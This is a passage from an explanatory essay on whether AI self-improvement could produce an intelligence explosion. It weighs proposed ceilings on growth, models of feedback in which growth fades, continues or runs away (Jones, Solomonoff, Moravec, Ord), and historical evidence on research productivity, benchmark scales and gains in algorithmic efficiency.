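This doesn't prove that the AI trend will continue. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks, so a rising curve may be weak evidence of reliable work or general intelligence. The ceiling could also be just beyond the latest data point, but a sceptic who places it there needs evidence about what would stop growth.

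### Five proposed limits

In the early 2020s, sceptics often cited as evidence five limits that they expected AI to meet soon. They concluded that AI might reach the level of a very intelligent person who remembers everything people have ever learned, but would not go far beyond it.

The first limit was computing power, because engineers were finding it harder to shrink transistors. The second was algorithms, where the biggest gains tend to come early. Sorting algorithms, for example, became much faster between 1956 and 1959 and have improved only slightly since. The third was data, because AI developers had already used much of the text in books and on the Internet, and each further gain seemed to need far more data. The fourth was the pace of science, since an AI can think of hypotheses quickly but still has to test them in the real world. The last was chaos, because weather and politics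 are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is.

The claim about data has held up least well. It assumed that AI learns mainly from what people have written, and that a machine cannot produce useful new data except in games such as chess and Go, whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly. Much recent progress has come from having models attempt problems that a computer can mark, such as those in programming and mathematics, and learn from the attempts that succeed. The limit may still apply in fields where nobody has a clear way to score an answer, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that performance could plateau there.

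The claims about chips and algorithms have also been poor short-term predictions. Companies bought many more chips even as progress in shrinking transistors slowed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and did not expect algorithms, computing power or data to be a major obstacle over the following 12 months. METR added that it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the review and had no confidence in the conclusion.

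The arguments about experiments and chaos have held up better, but they apply less to AI research than to other fields. A new drug has to be tested in patients, whereas an AI can test a new training method on the same kind of computer that the finished system will use, provided it has enough chips. Chaos limits what any mind can achieve in the world, but an AI can write a better training program without predicting chaotic events such as elections.

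Defenders of the five limits sometimes add that a single limit is enough to end exponential growth. But a limit has little effect until growth comes near it, so five limits at a million times AI's current level would constrain it less than one limit at twice that level.

### When a population can raise its own ceiling

The best reply to the comparison with bacteria is that AI research raises the ceiling. A colony in a dish has a fixed supply of sugar, and bacteria that divide faster only use it up sooner. But a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, as if the bacteria needed half as much sugar each time their numbers doubled.

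Kurzweil made much the same point in a reply printed with Modis's chapter. He wrote that S-curves are typical of organisms of fairly fixed complexity competing for finite local resources. He agreed that a single technology also follows an S-curve, but said that inventors then move to another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could go no further, then switched to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He put the physical limits of computing trillions of times above the technology of the day.

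He also gave an example of gains from software. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a particular production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. One problem chosen for its large gains can't represent all software, but it does show that performance can improve even if the stock of chips stays the same.

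Even Modis's oil example has turned out this way. The amount of oil underground is about as fixed as a supply can be, but the amount people could recover grew when drillers learned to extract it from shale. Annual production in the United States then more than doubled between 2008 and 2019 and passed its 1970 peak.

The logistic equation can include a moving ceiling. Suppose that each improvement in AI also raises the ceiling, so that K always stays at twice the current level. Then X/K is always one half, and the equation becomes:

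dX/dt = rX(1 − ½) = (r/2)X

This is ordinary exponential growth at half the unlimited rate, and it never ends. There is always a ceiling at twice the current level, but it rises as the level does, so its existence doesn't mean that growth is about to stop.

The ceiling has to keep up, however. Suppose it starts at ten times the level of AI but only doubles each time AI improves fourfold:

| Level of AI | Ceiling |
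|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 16 | 40 |
| 64 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 |

AI ends up at ten times the original ceiling and then stops improving. Growth would continue only if research raised the ceiling at least as fast as AI improved.

A rising ceiling doesn't cause an explosion by itself either. However high K becomes, the bracket in the equation can't exceed 1, so the percentage growth rate can't exceed r. A self-sustaining acceleration also requires r to rise, for example because better AI completes each round of research faster. Kurzweil therefore answers the claim that growth must soon stop, but he doesn't show that growth will speed up.

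Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but in *There Will Be No Singularity* he expects slow periods between them. In his longer chapter, he argues that the whole series also follows a larger S-curve. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) gives some support to the idea of successive waves, finding that a series of logistic curves fits the history of AI technology better than a single logistic curve or an exponential. Both sceptics and optimists can draw on this history, because every wave so far has slowed and another has always followed. The fit doesn't show how many waves are still to come.

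### The growth of the human population

The human population is a poor example of logistic growth because it grew super-exponentially for most of history. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, so a population ten times as large grew at about ten times the percentage rate. In Kremer's explanation, more people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted let the land support more people, who had still more ideas. The carrying capacity therefore rose faster as the population grew.

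The economy shows a similar pattern. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that output doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Estimates for the distant past are rough, but the differences are so large that considerable errors would not change the pattern.

If a population's growth rate stays proportional to its size, the population reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the world had a little over 8 billion people. The growth rate had peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of their article, and has since fallen below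 1%.

The earlier part of this history gives considerable support to people who expect an intelligence explosion. Once humans could invent things, their population escaped the bacterial pattern for a very long time, and invention is what AI would contribute. The feedback was slow for humans because a child takes about twenty years to become an inventor, whereas copying an AI system onto another chip takes far less time.

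Sceptics can draw as much support from how this growth ended. The curve had fitted for two thousand years, but it failed almost as soon as someone published it. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they preferred to having more children. Food had not run out, and he cites a calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people. The feedback loop broke because better technology no longer led to more people, while the population was still far below any physical ceiling.

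The corresponding step for AI is from better systems to more AI research. That step could also fail if companies ran out of money for chips, governments restricted the research, or customers bought up the computing power for other uses. But unlike population growth, it doesn't depend on a desire for children. As long as a company profits from faster research, it has a reason to use each improvement to do more of it.

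### Six kinds of ceiling

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes six places where AI might level off.

| Ceiling | What sets it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and cannot predict some chaotic events |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best possible computers and algorithms still need matter and energy, and the solar system has one star |
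| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible use of the same computing power |
| Training data | Existing data leave out much that people know but have never put into words |
| The starting system | The first AI to improve itself may have a weakness that stops it early |

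AI research cannot raise the first of these ceilings, and the second can rise only very slowly, through expansion to other stars. Both are probably very far above present systems. The ceilings set by chips, algorithms and data are likely to be lower, but research can raise them. For example, an AI that could no longer improve neural networks could look for a better method.

Whether an AI could invent a new kind of design depends partly on the starting system, because this may take different abilities from improving a known design. An AI that was very good at improving designs but poor at inventing them would progress quickly until it had the best neural network possible, and then stall. People could still find the next method, but progress would return to a human pace while they looked. This is a more plausible route to an early plateau than any limit on intelligence itself. It also means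 that two intelligence explosions with different starting points could end at very different levels.

An intelligence explosion can also happen below a ceiling, and the existence of a ceiling doesn't determine how fast AI will improve before reaching it. The paper describes a sequence in which AI first improves at the pace of human research, then speeds up as it takes over that research, then grows at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally levels off. The growth curve is S-shaped, like that of the bacteria, with an intelligence explosion in the middle.

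### Whether people are near the top

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, examined whether intelligence itself has a limit, using a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its expected performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer could run AIXI, but other agents could come closer and closer to its score. Intelligence defined this way has a ceiling, which at face value would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

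Hutter's examples show that a ceiling on intelligence can be easy or hard to reach. If tic-tac-toe were the only activity in the world, perfect play would be easy to learn, and no being could be more intelligent than one that had learned it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end of the game. Chess players can therefore keep improving for a very long time despite the ceiling.

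Many adults play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so machines can only equal them, but the best human chess players turned out to be well below what machines could reach. The gap between human level and the ceiling therefore depends on the task. It may be small when there are few possibilities or when luck decides most of the outcome, and large when the task rewards searching through many possibilities. Designing AI systems looks much more like the second kind of task, because the number of possible designs is enormous and people have tried very few of them.

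Hutter finds no good argument that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and nothing suggests that the scale ends with us. He doubts that people are already almost as good at achieving their goals as anything could be, but he cannot rule it out. The general argument supports the sceptics' view that intelligence has a ceiling, but it gives no reason to place that ceiling at the human level.

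Even near the ceiling, a small gain in intelligence could matter. Hutter notes that in a competition between very able agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or holds power, just as a split second decides a race. If people scored 0.90 on his scale and machines reached 0.99, the machines' lead might therefore be decisive, although an increase of a tenth hardly sounds like an explosion.

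Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible in a society of digital minds with fixed computing resources, even if they improved their algorithms. He gave little argument for this, and the 43,000-fold gain in production planning suggests that algorithms can improve more on fixed hardware than he assumed. Current AI algorithms may have either less room for improvement than that or more.

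Chalmers argued that even if the ceiling were close to the human level, machines could still outpace people through speed. Hutter imagines outsiders recording a society of such machines and playing it back in slow motion. They could then follow what was going on, but they would fall further behind the longer they watched.

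## The mathematics of self-improvement: when growth fades, continues or runs away

A ceiling limits how far AI can improve but doesn't determine how fast it gets there. The speed depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner or later. Many models of self-improvement describe this feedback with a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent p (the power to which the equation raises A) is the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, better AI does not speed up research, and A rises by the same amount every month. If p is 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

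### Three kinds of growth

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k × A^(p − 1)

When p is 1, the right-hand side is k, so the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. That factor is about 1.15 for p = 0.8 and 0.87 for p = 1.2. Small differences in p have large effects over many doublings, as the table shows for a first doubling that takes 12 months.

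| | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling takes | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| A has grown a thousandfold by | month 242 | month 120 | month 70 |
| A has grown a millionfold by | month 1,210 | month 240 | month 87 |
| A reaches infinity | never | never | month 93 |

At p = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months because each takes 13% less time than the one before. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the general formula for this time as A₀^(1 − p) / (k(p − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level.

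At p = 0.8, the percentage growth rate of A falls, but A never stops growing. It eventually passes any given level, though it takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold and a century to grow a millionfold. Someone who expects diminishing returns can therefore still expect AI to overtake people, but without runaway growth.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that p = 2 produces a singularity, and then found that any value above 1 does. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the date moves further into the future as p approaches 1 but never disappears. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model reaches infinity at month 24 for p = 2 and around month 179 for p = 1.1. For p = 1.01 it takes about 145 years, which is longer than a human lifetime.

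### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains how economists have adapted it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability |
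| L | The amount of research labour |
| δ (delta) | The productivity of each researcher |
| λ (lambda) | The effect of duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as much labour produces twice as much progress. At λ = 0.8, it produces only 1.74 times as much |
| β (beta) | How much harder ideas get. At β = 0 they get no harder. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve |

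If the number of researchers stays fixed, p equals 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth fades. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because a growing population had supplied more researchers.

AI changes the calculation because more efficient AI also provides more research labour. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed amount of computing power, C. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

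dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δ and C are constant, this has the same form as the original equation, with k = δ × C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from each doubling of efficiency outweighs the extra difficulty.

For example, let λ be 0.8. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies its output by 1.74. If β is 0.6, the same doubling makes further percentage gains 1.52 times as hard. The growth rate then rises by 15% (1.74 / 1.52 ≈ 1.15), and p is 1.2. If β is 1, further percentage gains become twice as hard, so the growth rate falls by 13%, and p is 0.8.

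Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth runs away only in the first. The mathematics doesn't determine the values of λ and β.

Many authors report the ratio λ/β instead of p. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is above 1 exactly when p is, so either number can mark the threshold.

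The derivation assumes that only labour limits research. It also measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But a vast number of AI researchers might share the same weakness, so a model of labour can't show that intelligence would explode too.

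### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Computer scientists had already built similar models in which AI improved hardware instead of algorithms. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years while people do the research. Once machines are as capable as human computer scientists, buying more machines enlarges the research community. When the community is twice its original size, the doubling time falls to two years.

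The date of the singularity in this model depends on spending. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in about 4½ years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. The hundredfold cut makes the wait less than five times as long because the falling price of computing makes up for most of it.

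Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. Computing had become cheaper only because of radically new technologies, and nobody could be sure that more would follow. Still, he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He added that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share information far better than people can. That would mean a λ above 1 in Jones's equation.

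Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined how optimistic such assumptions have to be. In his first model, each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, but if the computers produce the knowledge, there is a singularity. Moravec considered this model too optimistic because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. Growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but there is again a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both faster and more numerous.

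Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an exchange with Moravec and Vinge in which he proposed a weaker feedback, with the rate of improvement proportional to A times the logarithm of A. He compared it to a network, where doubling the size doubles the number of people served but only slightly increases the value to each of them.

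Moravec solved an equation of this type. Starting from 1, A reaches 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and 194 million after three. An exponential with the same initial growth rate reaches only 2.7, 7.4 and 20. A stays finite at all times, but squaring the logarithm brings back the singularity. In continuous models, only a narrow range of assumptions lies between exponential growth and a singularity.

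Some economists exclude exponents above 1 because infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model doesn't have to hold for ever to be useful. The theory of gravity also contains infinities, which mark where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a model with p = 1.2 could correctly predict a thousandfold rise by month 70 and fail before month 93.

### Improvement in rounds

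The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But someone has to design a change, test it, often train a new system and put it to work before the change can speed up research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord worked out what happens when improvement comes in separate rounds.

He first considered rounds that all take the same time. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by its own square in each round, which corresponds to p = 2. After successive rounds it is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity in the time one round takes. The process with separate rounds never reaches infinity, because it completes only a finite number of rounds before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

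Ord then let the generation time vary, which leads to the theorem mentioned earlier. A reaches infinity by a definite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. These conditions are sufficient because infinitely many rounds then take place before that date and raise A past every finite level.

The condition on time is much harder to meet than the condition on gains, which is met even if every round adds the same amount. Rounds can keep getting shorter while their total length still eventually exceeds any limit. This happens if they take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on (12 months divided by the number of the round). AI that doubled in each of these rounds would grow about a billionfold in the first four years but would never reach infinity.

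A falling doubling time therefore doesn't show that a singularity is approaching. If each round in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 takes a year, the average doubling time within a round falls from 12 months to 7.6, then 4.3, then 2.2. It keeps falling towards zero, but the sequence never reaches a singularity. Ord suggests that governments should require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

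Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model within seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity, a rare exception in continuous models, becomes the default when improvement happens in separate rounds.

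This correction makes little difference while rounds are much shorter than doublings. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in steps, but they are so short that engineers can usually ignore them. In the example with p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 12 months and the eleventh takes three. If a round lasted three months, the continuous equation would be badly wrong by the eleventh doubling, but by then it would already have predicted a thousandfold rise. Ord's result is therefore a strong objection to the prediction of infinite growth, but a much weaker one to the prediction of a large rise beforehand.

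### Fast growth without a singularity

The halving series, Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, reaches infinity at month 48. If no doubling could take less than 1.5 months, the first five would still finish at months 24, 36, 42, 45 and 46.5, but each later doubling would take 1.5 months.

There is no longer a singularity, but growth is still so fast that the difference would hardly matter to people living through it. AI reaches 64 times its starting level by month 48 and 16,384 times a year later. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, getting that far would have taken 28 years instead of five.

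A minimum generation time doesn't always lead to a constant growth rate either. The outcome depends on how much each round adds:

- A fixed amount leads to linear growth.
- A fixed percentage leads to exponential growth.
- A rising percentage leads to growth that keeps accelerating.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled a fixed delay between improving an AI system and using it for research. Any delay, however short, ruled out a singularity in their model, but growth was still faster than exponential if λ was greater than β.

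In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. This is his judgement about AI and doesn't follow from his theorem, which allows a billionfold rise in four years.

### The phases of an explosion

The halving series with a minimum of 1.5 months can illustrate the phases Ord finds plausible, in which growth accelerates, then continues at a high but constant rate, and finally levels off. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, or about 20 doublings. The accelerating phase lasts nearly four years but includes only five of those doublings. Most of the other 15 come in the next two years, when growth is exponential. Someone watching only for acceleration would therefore miss the period when AI was changing fastest.

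### Infinities that depend on the measure

Some singularities result only from the way people measure progress. Suppose an AI system makes four mistakes per 100 hours of work in its first year, and then three, two, one and none in the following years. The number of mistakes falls steadily, but the average time between them rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100, and then becomes infinite.

Ord compares this to a problem in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates and that nothing there was really infinite.

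He thinks METR's time horizon could mislead people in a similar way, since it is tied to a particular set of software tasks, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out. METR chose this measure partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ge and colleagues explain that this limit makes accuracy useless for testing whether growth is exponential. But a measure with no upper limit can become infinite when a system masters only the kind of task in the test, even if the system is uncreative or needs far more examples than a person to learn something new.

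The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks linear or exponential. The chess ratings that Thorstad cited for their linear gains use a logarithmic scale, on which each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in those odds.

A singularity depends less on this choice. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. The singularity disappears only on a scale with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers.

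### What early measurements can show

Even perfect measurements of AI progress would reveal p only for the levels that AI has already passed. Suppose p is 1.2 for the first five doublings and 0.8 after that. The first five take 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and 6.9 months, just as they would if p stayed at 1.2 and growth reached a singularity at month 93. But the sixth also takes 6.9 months, the seventh takes 7.9, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before. p can also rise from below 1 to above 1 if researchers discover a much better method.

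The human population is a real example. It roughly followed the equation with p = 2 until shortly after *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extrapolated its growth to infinity. Ord concludes that a measured p above 1 is some evidence for a runaway and a p below 1 is some evidence against it, but that neither can settle the question unless researchers already know the form of the equation. He would also look at whether p is changing and how much shorter the rounds could get.

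Measurement error is a further problem when p is close to 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes 11.3 months at p = 1.01 and 12.8 months at p = 0.99. Only the first path leads to a singularity, but no existing measure of AI is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and the observer knows both the starting rate and how quickly it would rise in an explosion. Their example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p about 1.39. If each improvement doubles AI's capability, their formula implies that the observer needs eight or nine improvements to keep the risk of error at 5%. By then, about 10% of the expected time before the singularity is left. If each improvement adds only 1%, the observer needs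 about 130 of them, but about 60% of the time is left.

Even an observer who knew that an explosion was under way couldn't date the singularity precisely. If each improvement doubles capability, the 90% range for the time remaining until the singularity is about two to seven times the expected wait for the next doubling. If that wait were six months, the range would be about 13 to 43 months. The range narrows in months as the doublings speed up, but its upper end is always more than three times its lower end.

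## The historical record: how much research each improvement has cost

The equations for self-improvement don't specify how quickly research gets harder after the easy discoveries have been made. Economists have measured this in several industries, and AI researchers have begun to measure it in AI software. In the industries studied, progress has required more and more research. Sceptics treat this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, although the products of those industries never did the research themselves.

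### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here is a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 4% a year, and 200 researchers later achieve the same 4%, research productivity has halved.

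Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad used this estimate to argue against Bostrom. Bloom and colleagues reported falling research productivity in every area they examined. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States found that ideas were getting harder to find there too.

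Thorstad cites similar figures from earlier studies of medicine and farming. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Each dollar of research bought about half as much yield growth as before.

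Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the work, objects that part of such a decline can come from the choice of measure. Suppose a team of fixed size adds two bushels per acre to a crop's yield every year. That is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels and 2% when it is 100. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has halved, even though the team still adds two bushels a year. But percentages are the right measure for the question of an intelligence explosion, because a self-sustaining acceleration is a rise in the percentage growth rate.

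### When the product does the research

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, and each doubling of density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

People had to train and hire those extra researchers. If the researchers had instead been computer programs, and each doubling of chip density had doubled their number, a hundred researchers would have become two hundred, when the next doubling needed only 115 to take as long as the last. Each doubling would then have taken a little over half as long as the one before, even though research productivity kept falling.

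This supports the reply to Thorstad that doublings can speed up even as research productivity falls, as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last. It isn't a forecast for chips, because denser chips don't instantly become more researchers and someone has to build the factories.

Cunningham and colleagues write that in industries from farming to semiconductors, a fixed number of researchers could not have kept percentage growth steady. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms have reached the same result. Self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from AI adding to the research workforce.

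AI might also make the decline less steep. Thorstad concedes that research gets harder partly because people must master a growing body of knowledge before they can add to it, which is much less of a problem for AI. But he thinks the main cause is that the easy discoveries have already been made. AI research has used up some of its own easy discoveries, each of which gives a one-time gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

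### The chess argument

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used computer chess to make another argument from history on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace. Yet the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years.

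Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess. If a machine's skill at designing its successor grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then intelligence grows over time *T* roughly as *T* × log *T*. That is only slightly faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion. Felten thought such diminishing returns were very plausible for machine design but said nobody could be sure.

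Readers objected that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. At 50 points a year, which Felten gives as the historical pace, a program's odds against a fixed opponent double about every two and a half years. Over 30 years the odds grow more than 5,000-fold, while computing power grows about a millionfold. The objection refutes the claim that exponential inputs produced only linear gains, but a weaker case for diminishing returns remains because the odds grew more slowly than computing power.

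In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten replied that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, or the reverse. He preferred the usual chess rating because chess officials had chosen it and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes of equal width, 200 points each. These are good reasons to use the rating for ranking people, but they don't show how much a better chess program, let alone a better AI researcher, can accomplish.

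Felten also pointed out that no one can play better than perfectly, which is true on either scale. The computer scientist Ken Regan had estimated that perfect play would have a rating of around 3600. The best programs of the time were rated about 3400 to 3500, so Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. But this limit is specific to chess, and AI research has no known equivalent so close to present systems.

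Thorstad extends the argument beyond chess with a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

METR's time horizon, which appeared the year after Thorstad's paper, is a candidate. According to Tadepalli, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 on. But this measure has a scale problem too. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller step than going from two hours to four, so the shape of the curve depends partly on what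 people chose to measure.

### Shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score

The scale matters even more when a measure has an upper limit. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research is already giving diminishing returns. His evidence includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

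No model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Suppose one model raises the best score from 50% to 66%, and a later one raises it from 88% to 91.6%. The first gain is more than four times as large in points, but each model removes roughly 30% of the remaining errors.

El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of improvement from 2012 to 2025, without the sharp bend that an intelligence explosion would cause. However, he calculated the curve from the growth of computing power, using a fixed formula for how much a model improves with more of it. The curve therefore can't show faster progress in software, even if it occurred.

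Measures with higher ceilings show progress speeding up. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

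El Louadi makes a stronger point about the inputs. AI companies were spending far more each year, so this acceleration doesn't show that AI progress can sustain itself. But he also assumes that in an intelligence explosion, each improvement would need less effort than the last. The chip example shows that the effort can instead rise, as long as the supply of AI researchers rises faster.

### How fast AI algorithms have improved

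Measuring algorithmic efficiency avoids much of the trouble with scales, because it compares how much computing power different models need to reach the same score, whether that score is a percentage, a rating or a logarithm. If a 2023 model needed 900 units of computing power and a 2025 model needs 100, efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

Researchers rarely have two models that are so easily compared. Epoch AI instead combines the trend in its index with estimates of the computing power behind each model. It then estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from more computing power, and counts the rest as better software.

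Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of efficiency gains. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency had tripled every year in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain for all of AI development, including the later stages that teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. In 2026, Ho estimated a tenfold yearly gain for the same broad category. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 27, and a tenfold gain by 1,000.

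Measured progress is slower when the performance target is fixed and rather low. The computing time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A software intelligence explosion also depends on the computing power needed to run a finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year. This estimate is based on the prices of a small number of open models over a short period. Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5.

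The estimates differ so much partly because AI companies stopped saying how much computing power they use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of this information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms have improved AI capabilities more than additional computing power has in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the world's most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

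If a model used half as much computing power as outsiders assumed, its algorithms were twice as efficient as they calculated. Kaplan's correction therefore suggests that recent algorithms are better than outsiders estimated. It raises the estimated yearly rate of improvement only if the percentage overestimate has grown over time, because a constant one cancels out.

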